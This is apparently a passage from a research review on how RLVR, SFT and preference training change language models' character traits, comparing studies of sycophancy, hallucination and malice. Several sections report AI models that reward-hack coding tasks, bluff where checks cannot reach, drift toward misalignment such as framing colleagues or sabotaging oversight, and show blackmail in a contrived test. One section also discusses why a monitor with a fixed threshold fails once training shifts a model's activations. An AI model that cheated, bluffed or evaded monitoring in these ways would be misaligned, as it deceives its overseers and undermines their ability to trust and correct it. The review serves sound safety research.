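Oh and colleagues gave models the same mathematics problems under 16 personas, including a physics professor, a carpenter and a "dumb" character. They divided accuracy under the worst persona by accuracy under the best, so a score of 1 means the persona made no difference. On MATH500, Qwen3-32B, which was trained with RLVR, scored 0.97, while Llama 3.1 8B, which was not, scored 0.71. But Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.93 without RLVR, so model size may explain much of the gap.

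A judge model also compared solutions that Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote in the persona of a kindergartener. It rated Llama's as more childlike in 50% of pairs and Qwen's in 33%. Comparing two models from different families can't isolate the effect of RLVR, so the researchers also trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B in several ways on the same set of grade-school problems. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 under the worst and best personas, and two scores from PersonaGym, a test of role-playing.

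| Training | Worst persona | Best persona | Staying in character | Speaking in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| SFT on worked solutions | 30.3% | 37.2% | 2.53 | 2.31 |
| RLVR | 34.0% | 49.6% | 3.06 | 2.13 |
| RLVR with persona prompts | 41.0% | 48.6% | 3.41 | 2.44 |

RLVR made accuracy depend less on the persona, mainly by raising accuracy with the worst-performing persona. The theory predicts this, because the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ raises a weak persona's accuracy proportionally more than a strong one's. At β = 1, accuracies of 30% and 45% would become 54% and 69%, and their ratio would rise from 0.67 to 0.78. The benefit didn't carry over reliably to programming, where the stability score on easy problems fell from 0.74 to 0.72.

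The evidence that RLVR makes models worse at role-playing is weaker. The score for staying in character fell by 0.13, compared with 0.66 after SFT, and the average of all five PersonaGym scores rose slightly. The largest fall was in the score for speaking in character, which covers tone and jargon. This fall is more persuasive than the small one in staying in character, because we would expect it if training filters out ways of writing that don't help solve math problems.

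The last row of the table shows PerMix-RLVR, the paper's proposed method, which puts a random persona in front of each training problem. It improved role-playing even though the reward never depended on the persona. The divergence penalty may be responsible, since it compares the model with a reference model given the same persona prompt, and so penalises the model for dropping the persona. If so, setting the penalty's weight, β, to zero would remove the benefit.

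All of this concerns role-play on request. A model could get worse at imitating a carpenter without becoming more flattering or malicious by default.

### Why a 0/1 reward favours guessing

A 0/1 reward should affect proneness to hallucination more directly than any other trait. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing a date correctly. A guess earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the reward favours guessing. If the model starts by admitting ignorance half the time and its guesses get no more accurate, the best solution at β = 0.1 lowers that rate to 27%.

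The pressure to guess is weaker on questions the model has almost no chance of getting right. With a 1% chance per guess, about 92% of groups of eight guesses contain no correct answer, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from those groups. The questions most likely to encourage guessing are therefore the ones the model sometimes gets right.

Developers can change the incentive to guess by subtracting λ for a wrong answer. Guessing then has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1. *KARL* (2026), a paper on training models to recognise what they don't know, describes TruthRL, a reward scheme that distinguishes between correct answers, hallucinations and abstentions. *KARL* also reports that earlier refinements without an explicit option to abstain often left hallucination rates high. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning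 When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

Both results support the argument about incentives, but they compare one reward with another, so they don't establish how much ordinary 0/1 training raises hallucination above the starting model's rate. Measuring that would require testing the model on the same factual questions before and after training. Wrong answers and abstentions would need to be counted separately, because accuracy could rise even if the model also invented more answers.

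Too large a penalty causes the opposite failure. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small Qwen model that was right on 70% of the grade-school problems it answered. At that accuracy, the rule above favors answering when λ is below about 2.3. With λ near 3, the model kept answering, perhaps because its accuracy improved during training. With λ near 9, by the end of both runs, it claimed ignorance on at least 97% of problems, most of which it could have solved.

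### Bluffing where the check cannot reach

Bottman and Oblomkov's main experiments concern claims that a check can't confirm, such as the claim that a program has no bugs, which tests can only disprove. In one of their tasks, a model judges a program. It can answer "correct", which always earns a reward of b but is a bluff if the program has a bug. Or it can answer "buggy" and give an input meant to expose the bug, which earns r if it does.

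Before reinforcement learning, the researchers' 3-billion-parameter coding model found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts. If the reward for a working input (r) and the reward for a bluff (b) are both 1, an honest attempt earns 0.735 on average and a bluff earns 1, so training favours bluffing even though the model can usually find the bug. Honesty should survive when pr is greater than b, where p is the success rate. The researchers tested this rule on small models in seven conditions, covering code, abstention and logic puzzles, and honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run above the threshold.

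They then replaced the check with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the starting model's success rate, so the expected reward was the same at the start of training. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, every lottery run collapsed into bluffing. Of the nine runs with a real check, five stayed honest and two ended in between. A real check rewards better attempts, so the success rate rises, and honesty can start to earn more reward than bluffing before the model stops making honest attempts.

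The training also changed verdicts on problems it should not have affected. In the logic puzzles, an update on one puzzle initially moved the verdicts on the others almost as much, as if training were shifting a single shared bias. After 30 steps of training on buggy programs alone, the coding model called none of the correct programs correct, down from 80%. Rewarding "buggy" too heavily had a similar but milder effect. With pr at three times b, the two code models ended up calling only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct.

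Checking individual answers during training can thus change a model's general tendency, the closest thing in this work to a character trait. However, the researchers deliberately chose rewards that favored bluffing and measured it on the same kinds of tasks used in training. Their results therefore don't show whether a model that bluffs about programs also invents facts about history.

### Does reward hacking spread to other behaviour?

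MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. The tasks came from environments Anthropic uses to train its real models, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the result was general. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with two sizes each of Olmo 3 and gpt-oss in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

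Like MacDiarmid and colleagues, they told the models about possible cheats in two ways. In some runs, the prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them. In others, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts about the cheats, and the prompt didn't mention the cheats. They then trained the models on programming problems with a variant of GRPO. Afterwards, they measured misalignment with six tests, using a judge that counted only clear cases such as deliberate harm or power-seeking.

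The table gives results for the most misaligned runs that used prompts, and for all runs that used documents and in which the model learned to cheat.

| Model | Source of the cheats | Average over six tests | Highest rate on one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0–4.3% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Prompt | 4.1% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 10.0–12.8% | 65% |
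| Olmo 32B | Documents | 5.7–6.3% | 25% |

The averages make the misalignment look broader than it was. In the worst Olmo 7B run, one test, Frame Colleague, accounts for almost 11 of the 12.8 points, and the other five tests averaged about 2%. Still, the effect of reinforcement learning isn't small compared with that of fine-tuning on insecure code, the original method for producing emergent misalignment, which raised Olmo 32B's average by only about 4 points.

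Some of the misalignment came from training on the documents alone, which raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported no such rise. Golechha and colleagues also trained honest copies in the same way but with the cheats disabled. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its honest copy. The difference was less clear for Olmo 7B because its honest copy had also drifted slightly towards misalignment. This drift weakly suggests that even honest RLVR can affect character.

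A third group of researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b by reinforcement learning alone, on a wider variety of coding tasks. They gave the models no documents or prompts describing the cheats. Both models learned to cheat and sometimes did so on unfamiliar tasks, but their scores on the same six tests stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi had also sometimes failed before the training.

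One possible explanation is that documents and prompts present the cheats as one kind of behaviour and may link it to a bad character, whereas a model that finds many tricks by itself may learn them as separate skills. Documents aren't necessary for the misbehaviour, though, since models also misbehaved in the prompted runs.

Whether a model has been told not to cheat may also matter, because one that cheats anyway is learning to ignore instructions. The persona selection model would predict a worse character from that. The third group tested this by adding a stern prohibition partway through training. The models soon went back to cheating and still showed no broad misalignment. But they had already learned to cheat before the prohibition was added, so the test doesn't show what a prohibition from the start would have done.

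The starting model is the explanation that fits best. Golechha and colleagues started their Olmo runs from versions without preference training, and in the documents setting they started from base models, as MacDiarmid and colleagues did. Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b were finished chat models whose character was already firmly trained. This comparison isn't proof, because the model families and tasks also differed. Running the same cheatable tasks from Olmo 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints would test the explanation directly.

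### When the reward favours bad answers

Experiments at OpenAI also found that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the starting model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with graders that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice about health, law or car maintenance. As training went on, the model became more likely to express malice or recommend crimes when answering unrelated questions. The effect was substantially stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, but earlier safety training made no meaningful difference in supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o. They suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own responses.

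The graders were prompted language models, so this wasn't strictly RLVR. But each response earned only a score, as in RLVR, and the model saw no examples of malicious writing, so the malice must have come from what it had already learned. An ordinary program could create a similar incentive if it checked responses against a wrong answer key or used tests that missed security holes.

Some of the models' chains of thought named a character. The original o3-mini often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT. After it was trained on bad answers, its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona or to "AntiGPT" instead.

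To find out what had changed internally, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice and examined it with a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten that had the most control over misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced such answers.

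This feature is effectively a malice direction. The researchers obtained it without asking the model to act maliciously, so it avoids the weaknesses of the usual extraction prompts. It covers only some kinds of bad behaviour. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found a second group of features, related to answering questions and giving advice, that protect against misalignment. Strengthening them made misaligned models aligned again, but weakening them misaligned the original model only to a limited extent. Malice can therefore increase because a bad character becomes more active or because the ordinary assistant becomes less active. A monitor that measures only a malice direction could miss a decline in the assistant's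 activity.

Later work found similar changes elsewhere. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) fine-tuned four models on misaligned data and found that only 7% to 27% of features changed. Features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play became more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted persona directions before any misaligned training. This gives better evidence that the directions help cause the misalignment than extracting them from an already misaligned model would.

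These activation measurements come mostly from supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning on bad answers, the evidence is the model's behaviour and chain of thought. Wang and colleagues also studied a case closer to reward hacking, a model trained to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before, and on other tests it showed more deception, hallucination and sabotage of oversight. The near-zero scores of Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b therefore don't rule out a similar internal change.

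Misalignment also depends on the proportion of bad answers. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad fine-tuning examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, although the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5%. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign a model that insecure code had misaligned. If reinforcement learning behaves similarly, then in a run where the model cheats occasionally but solves most problems honestly, the honest solutions might keep reversing any misalignment the cheating causes.

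### What RLVR changes inside the model

Few experiments have measured trait directions across an RLVR stage, and the one on Olmo 3 measured steering gains but not position. There is even less evidence on proneness to hallucination. The experiments on guessing examined answers and rewards, and none measured a hallucination direction before and after RLVR.

Bottman and Oblomkov did measure one direction throughout their logic-puzzle runs, though it represents a fact about the puzzle rather than a trait. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a linear classifier to the model's activations to distinguish puzzles whose goal follows from the given facts from impossible ones. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. The classifier still ranked the two kinds of puzzle well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but the activations for impossible puzzles had moved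 so far along the direction that the original cut-off misclassified 55% to 98% of them.

So the signal was still readable, but its position had changed, and a monitor with a fixed cut-off would have failed. The researchers conclude that the collapsed models still represent the truth. That is plausible, but the starting model was almost always honest, so when the researchers fitted the classifier, the truth was nearly always the same as the answer the model intended to give. The remaining signal could partly be a leftover inclination to answer honestly that is too weak to change the output.

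In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) studied how simple an internal change could deliver the benefits of RLVR. They froze all of a model's weights and trained a single vector, added to the residual stream at one layer, using rewards for correct mathematics. The training algorithm, RLOO, resembles GRPO. At many layers, one vector recovered a substantial part of the gain from training the whole model. The same group had previously shown that training a vector at every layer could match full training.

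Much of the improvement in mathematics from RLVR can therefore be achieved by adding constant vectors to the model's activations, as in steering, without changing its weights. This doesn't show that ordinary RLVR works that way, because the weights were frozen and only the vectors could be trained.

At the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector mostly made the model begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the original model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. This is an example of the style filter acting on a single word, since the reward didn't specify how a solution should begin, but answers that began with "To" were correct more often. In Llama 3.1 8B, the favoured opening was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

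The vectors didn't always work in related models. Those trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 94% of their benefit in the chat version, but in the 7-billion-parameter family, vectors from the mathematics version made the chat version worse. Within one model, such a vector has the same form as a trait direction at the same layer, so the cosine between them would show whether pushing the model towards correct answers also pushes it towards flattery, fabrication or malice.

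## When the methods are compared side by side, is the reward what makes the difference?

To isolate the effect of the reward, a researcher would train copies of one model on the same prompts with the same algorithm and change only the source of the reward. The closest attempt is an unreviewed 2026 series of six blog posts by one researcher, who shares code under the name JNK234. Its reinforcement-learning runs used a learned reward model, so the series compares algorithms and training data but doesn't compare checkable rewards with preferences.

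### One sycophantic model, repaired in several ways

*I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic* starts by creating a sycophantic model to repair. Qwen3-8B wrote flattering, wrong answers to 817 factual questions under four kinds of pressure, such as an appeal to a professor's authority. The researcher then trained the model on 3,236 of these answers with supervised fine-tuning. After this training, it gave up 60% of its correct answers when a user asked "Are you sure?" and suggested a different answer, up from 26% before.

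DPO, IPO and SimPO were then used to repair this model with the same 3,074 pairs, each containing a chosen honest answer and a rejected sycophantic one. Let ρ be the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO formula. DPO minimises −ln σ(βρ), so its gradient shrinks once ρ is large. IPO minimises (ρ − 1/(2β))², which moves ρ towards a fixed target of 5 when β is 0.1. SimPO drops the reference model and compares the two answers' average log-probability per token, with a minimum margin between them.

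For GRPO, the researcher fitted a reward model to the same pairs and had the language model write eight answers to each prompt. The constitution-based runs used new data, which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct produced by rewriting the sycophantic model's answers according to one of seven principles, such as not changing an answer just because the user disagrees. One run used fine-tuning on 2,683 rewrites. Another used DPO, with the rewrite as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one.

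| Model | Agrees with a wrong answer | Drops a correct answer | Flatters the user's work | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 39.3% | 25.9% | 11.5% | 25.6% |
| Sycophantic model | 60.4% | 60.0% | 19.6% | 46.7% |
| DPO | 44.7% | 26.4% | 9.5% | 26.8% |
| IPO | 41.7% | 25.7% | 17.0% | 28.1% |
| SimPO | 27.5% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 17.6% |
| GRPO | 31.1% | 8.2% | 11.3% | 16.9% |
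| Constitution-based SFT | 51.8% | 38.5% | 14.2% | 34.8% |
| Constitution-based DPO | 28.9% | 14.6% | 6.1% | 16.6% |

The last column is the average of the other three, within rounding, in every row except SimPO's. SimPO's three rates average 14.6%, not the published 17.6%. If the separate rates are right, SimPO was the best repair, so the published order of the top three is unreliable.

The table still partly answers the question, because it shows that the algorithm mattered about as much as the source of the preferences. Four algorithms used the same preference pairs, and their published averages range from 16.9% to 28.1%. With DPO kept and the pairs changed, the average fell from 26.8% to 16.6%.

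The format of the reward mattered too. *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace* also ran GRPO with the reward model's scores converted to +1 or −1 at a threshold, to imitate RLVR. Average sycophancy was 31.2%, nearly double the figure with graded scores. By mid-training, all eight answers earned the same reward in half of the groups, so the model learned nothing from those groups. A learned model still judged the answers, so this run is weak evidence about real verifiable rewards. But it suggests that pass-or-fail and graded scores can give different results even when the underlying judgement is the same.

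Each figure comes from a single run, and the researcher tuned some methods more than others. SimPO took four attempts and GRPO with graded scores took three, while the posts describe only one DPO run. The extra attempts could make SimPO and GRPO look better than DPO. The IPO result is also doubtful, because its margin reached 35 when the formula should have pulled it back to 5, and the model's accuracy on plain questions fell from 61.6% to 46.6%.

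### Did the constitution make the difference?

The principles were not the only difference between the two DPO runs, though the runs look like the best evidence about the source of the reward because *Constitutional AI Beat Every Method I'd Tried* reports the same trainer and settings for both. A much larger model wrote the chosen answers, and the rejected answers came from the sycophantic model itself instead of a separate data-generation pipeline. The rewrites were also longer than the originals (a median of 432 characters against 368), and DPO is known to exploit length.

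The most serious problem is that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both wrote the chosen answers and judged the finished models, so a model may have scored well partly because it had learned to write like its teacher. As with Open Character Training, there is no control that uses the same teacher without the written principles. This study also lacks an evaluation by a different judge.

The starting points probably differed as well, since the sycophantic model averages 46.7% in the early posts and 44.7% in the last two. The researcher no longer has the earlier checkpoint.

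The constitution wasn't enough by itself, because fine-tuning on the same rewrites gave the worst result of any repair. The researcher explains this by saying that the model needed the contrast with its own bad answers. Blank and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning on chosen answers transferred much less sycophancy than DPO did. But the DPO run also made four times as many updates (160 against 40), which could explain some of the gap.

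How well a constitution works also depends on the model that applies it. When the sycophantic 8B model criticised its own answers to 50 prompts, it caught most breaches of the principle against flattery but none of the breaches of the principle about keeping its position. This is weak evidence, because there were only about seven prompts per principle. The success of constitution-based DPO may also not repeat in other models. Zhang reports in *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering* that in earlier work with Llama 3-8B, the method made the model more harmless but less helpful, and the final model collapsed.

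### What the probes found

The researcher also trained a linear classifier, or probe, at each of the model's 36 layers to predict whether the answer will be sycophantic from the activation at the prompt's last token. Testing a probe on the model it was trained on measures readability, or how well that model's activations predict sycophancy. Applying the sycophantic model's probe unchanged to a repaired model shows whether the old signal still predicts sycophancy there.

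*My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy* concludes from 500 prompts that constitution-based DPO made sycophancy more readable and that GRPO changed the representation most. The first conclusion is based on the best layer's AUROC, which was 0.877 in the constitution-based DPO model and 0.853 in the sycophantic model. The second is based on the old probe's AUROC averaged over layers, which was 0.651 on the GRPO model and 0.701 on the constitution-based DPO model. On the untrained model it was 0.661.

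The difference between 0.877 and 0.853 is too small to support a conclusion. If about 150 of the 500 answers were sycophantic, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.02, and picking the best of 36 layers adds uncertainty.

The argument for GRPO depends on a measurement that changed a lot from post to post. The table gives the old probe's average AUROC on each repaired model.

| Repaired model | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 6 |
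|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.677 | 0.677 | 0.784 | – |
| SimPO | 0.503 | 0.429 | 0.676 | – |
| IPO | – | 0.365 | 0.538 | – |
| GRPO | – | – | 0.665 | 0.651 |

The title of Part 2, *DPO Hides Sycophancy. SimPO Reorganizes It*, is based on the contrast between 0.677 and 0.503. Two posts later, SimPO's figure was 0.676, up 0.25 from Part 3. That rise is five times the gap between GRPO and constitution-based DPO. A finding about IPO also reversed between posts. In *Deeper Alignment Made a Worse Model*, removing IPO's main sycophancy direction and training a new probe barely changed the AUROC (0.811 before, 0.814 after), but in the next post the same operation reduced it from 0.982 to 0.372.

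More prompts would not fix every problem. Each model's labels come from its own answers, so "sycophantic" means something different for each model. Suppose the original model gives in on most questions, but the repaired one gives in only when it doesn't know the answer. The old probe could then fail because the sycophantic answers now occur on different questions, even if the repair didn't change the activations. The GRPO model also seems to come from the lost checkpoint, while the Part 6 probe comes from its replacement, and this mismatch alone could lower the AUROC.

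Starting from an artificially sycophantic model is another weakness. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows that fine-tuning on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations that reveal the subject. The sycophantic model's probe may partly detect such traces, which a model that became sycophantic through ordinary preference training might not have.

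In a test that didn't depend on the probes, the researcher retrained the DPO-repaired model and the untrained model on the sycophantic answers. After 5 steps, the repaired model was already more sensitive to pressure from the user than the untrained model was after 50. This supports the view that preference training can leave a trait easy to restore. The posts report this test only for DPO, so it's unclear whether GRPO or a constitution would make the trait harder to restore.

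### Does training on fresh responses change a model less?

GRPO trains on-policy, meaning on answers the model has just written, while DPO usually trains on a fixed set. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give good evidence that this difference matters whatever the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer chemistry questions with four methods, all of which favoured correct answers. GRPO and a simpler method that only reinforces correct answers used the model's own responses, while SFT and SimPO used responses from elsewhere.

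At the same accuracy, the on-policy methods had changed the model's output probabilities much less, and the model had kept more of its other abilities. Like GRPO, SimPO learns from wrong answers as well as right ones, but it behaved like SFT. So the origin of the responses seems to make the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a score where 1 means that the relations between paragraphs are unchanged, RL-trained models scored 0.94 and SFT-trained models 0.56.

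This is because the closest model to the original that answers every question correctly keeps the original's correct answers in the same proportions and drops the wrong ones. Its divergence from the original is −ln P, where P is the original model's chance of answering correctly. In the earlier example of plain and chatty solutions, P is 0.5, so the divergence is 0.69. Answering correctly in the plain style alone would raise it to 1.20. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that on-policy training finds the closest solution even without a divergence penalty, under idealised conditions that a neural network doesn't fully meet.

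A comparison between DPO on fixed pairs and RLVR would therefore tend to show a larger overall change from DPO, even if the source of the reward made no difference. The effect on a single trait is harder to predict. With the toy flattery direction (2, 0, 2), a shift of (1, 0, 1) raises the position along that direction by 1.41, while the larger shift (0, 5, 0) doesn't change it. None of these experiments measured a character trait, so we can't tell from them whether on-policy training preserves character traits as well as abilities.

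The share of weights left unchanged by training distinguishes SFT from the other methods, but it doesn't separate RLVR from preference training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each stage. SFT left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning and preference training left 68.5% to 96% unchanged. DPO left 81% and 95% unchanged in two Tülu 3 models. GRPO left 68.5% unchanged in a mathematics model, and reinforcement learning left 86% unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

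Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that weights stay unchanged mainly because the model trains on responses close to what it would write anyway. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the unchanged weights in their own runs to the bfloat16 number format. In that format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so a much smaller update is lost to rounding. When they trained in a more precise format, the model performed just as well and no longer had unchanged weights. A count of unchanged weights therefore mostly shows that the updates were small.

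Small updates can still matter. According to *Sparse but Critical*, RLVR changes next-token probabilities at only a small fraction of positions. Changing even one position can have a large effect. For example, the single vector of Sinii and colleagues got much of its benefit from making answers begin with "To".

### The same preferences can move a model by different amounts

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' stances on contested topics, which are closer to character. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 topics throughout training, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. SFT changed the models' stances quickly and strongly. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on real conversations with GPT-3.5, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it within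 the first 9% of training. When the training data was a synthetic dataset instead, support for immigration rose by 15 points.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on two standard datasets then caused "minimal to no value drift", because the chosen and rejected answers rarely differ in stance. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, since on one of the datasets support on climate change rose by 27 points with SimPO and 20 with PPO, larger changes than the synthetic SFT data had produced on immigration. The changes on abortion were 13 points or less.

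They next built pairs in which one answer supports a position and the other opposes it. On the same pairs, DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter model's support for immigration by 53 points, SimPO by 15 and PPO by none. The effect of "preference training" on this dataset therefore ranged from no change to 53 points, depending on the algorithm.

DPO had more effect than SimPO here, whereas SimPO had more effect in the sycophancy series. On-policy training had the least effect here, though it was among the most effective repairs in the sycophancy series. Differences in settings could easily explain both reversals. In the sycophancy series, GRPO changed nothing in 576 steps at the first learning rate the researcher tried, and gave its best result at a rate 20 times higher. Bhatia and colleagues likewise found that PPO moved the model's values further when they weakened the divergence penalty.

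For DPO, a smaller β reportedly gave less drift, although in theory it should let the model move further. One possible reason is that β also scales the size of DPO's early updates, so a run with a small β may stop well short of its best solution. Using the same β for every method doesn't keep the trained models at the same distance from the starting model, so researchers have to measure the divergence itself.

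### Which way the other differences push

RLVR probably looks harmless because of the subject matter of its prompts. An arithmetic problem gives a model little chance to flatter anyone, whereas preference data often contain opinions and personal problems. The effects of training can spread to other subjects, but unevenly. After Qwen3-8B was trained to be sycophantic on factual questions alone, it flattered bad arguments far more often (39% of the time, up from 3%) but validated wrong mathematics slightly less often. The GRPO repair, which used factual pairs, left flattery of poems at 32.5%, higher than the untrained model's 29.7%. If RLVR on mathematics leaves sycophancy unchanged, the reason could therefore be the subject rather than the reward.

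The order of the training stages can bias the comparison in either direction. RLVR can look weak when it comes last, as it did in Olmo 3, because earlier training has already made the same changes or left the model's character harder to move. Bhatia and colleagues saw such resistance with DPO, which strongly amplified a stance the SFT model already favoured but moved the model only partway towards the opposite one. The last stage can also undo earlier changes, and a comparison of finished models would then overstate its effect.

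More training generally makes a method's effect look larger, at least until the model has learned what it can from the reward. The RLVR stage of a small open model is usually short, which again tends to make RLVR's effect look small. Matching the number of steps doesn't make the comparison fair, because groups of responses with identical rewards give GRPO no learning signal. Two runs of 500 steps could therefore contain very different amounts of useful feedback.

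Distance from the starting model needs more care than the other differences because the reward partly causes it. If a preference reward makes a model more sycophantic mainly by moving it further from the starting model, comparing models at equal distance would hide that effect. Comparing them after equal training would mix it with every other cause of movement. Both comparisons are useful because they measure different things.

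### An experiment that would separate the causes

The SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 would be a good starting point, since it hasn't yet had preference training and its data are public. The prompts could be factual questions with known answers, half of them including the user's own belief, which is right half the time. Every copy would train with GRPO on the same prompts in the same order. The reward would be the only difference:

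- a program that compares the final answer with a key;
- a reward model that has learned from people's comparisons;
- a judge model that applies written principles;
- a lottery, to show what GRPO does when the reward carries no information.

The reward model and the judge should start from the same network, so that neither is more capable than the other. Their scores should be converted to pass or fail, with thresholds that pass the same share of answers as the program does. The lottery should pass answers at the same rate. Using pass or fail throughout removes the difference in format that may have spoiled the binary run in the sycophancy series.

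Five seeds for each of the four rewards would make 20 runs. Frequent checkpoints would let researchers compare models after the same number of steps and at the same divergence, measured on a common set of ordinary chat prompts. At each comparison, they would take all four measurements for sycophancy, proneness to hallucination and malice. They would measure each model's position along the starting model's direction, extract each direction twice to estimate noise, and report unsteered scores alongside the gains from steering. To measure readability, they would use a newly trained classifier as well as the old one.

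| Possible result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Position differs between rewards at equal divergence | The reward changes the model's default character, beyond how far it moves the model overall |
| Position differs after equal steps but not at equal divergence | Some rewards move the model further, but not more towards the trait for a given distance |
| Every reward moves position about as far as the lottery | The algorithm causes the change |
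| A direction rotates, but the old and new versions steer equally well | The rotation has little effect on how strongly the model shows the trait |
| Steering gain falls and the unsteered score stays low | The model has become harder to push towards the trait |
| The old classifier fails but a new one works | The signal has moved, and a monitor would need refitting |
| Differences between rewards are no larger than between seeds | Any effect of the reward is too small for this experiment to detect |

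An answer key penalises agreement with a false belief, so a fall in sycophancy under that reward would be unsurprising. The researchers should repeat the experiment with questions in which the user states no belief. The key then neither rewards nor penalises agreement, so any change in sycophancy is a side effect. If the three rewards differ only when users state beliefs, then the content of the prompts determines whether the choice of reward affects sycophancy.

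A small extension would compare training on fresh responses with training on fixed ones. Each reward would score one batch of answers from the starting model, and DPO would train on pairs from that batch. If DPO and GRPO gave different results under the same reward at equal divergence, the source of the reward could not explain the difference.

### From small open models to large ones

Researchers can use small models with an RLVR stage as light as Olmo 3's to learn how to measure a trait and which causes to control for, but not how large the changes will be after heavy reinforcement learning.

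By the formula for the closest solution, a model that already solves half of its tasks needs a divergence of only 0.69 to solve them all, while one that solves one in a thousand needs at least ln 1000, or 6.9. On-policy training may still find the closest solution on hard tasks, but that solution is far from the starting model. Long tasks with tools also give a model more ways to cheat, and a reward that favours cheating could change its character in ways that would not appear in a short run on mathematics. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how their results apply to the largest models.

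Researchers could test the effect of reinforcement learning directly on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an open model trained with it for over 8,000 steps from a published base model, with no SFT or preference training in between. They could extract trait directions from the base model and measure them in R1-Zero. Any change beyond measurement noise would have to come from reinforcement learning. Extracting directions from the base model would require character descriptions like those in the pretraining study of Olmo 3.

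Only the developer can make such measurements on proprietary models, so the most relevant evidence about them is behavioural. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved much like the production versions on tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task. The team had not expected this and warns that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

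This suggests that even in a commercial model, the later stages may change character less than expected. But SFT examples often come from earlier models. If some of Gemini's came from models trained with reinforcement learning, the SFT-only versions could have inherited its effects. Shenfeld and colleagues showed a similar effect, in which SFT on the output of an RL-trained model reproduced that model's balance between learning a new skill and forgetting.

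Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes three traits that SFT-only Gemini has and other models do not: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. A study of Olmo 3 could not have predicted them. A developer has to measure its own checkpoints, starting with the one after SFT, to learn which traits its training produces.

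## Can trait directions warn of trouble during supervised fine-tuning?

To test how a checkpoint behaves, a developer has to generate answers to a set of questions and have a judge model score them. Measuring a trait direction takes much less compute because the model only has to process prompts. If the measurements were reliable, the developer could take them throughout a training run and run the full test only on checkpoints with suspicious measurements.

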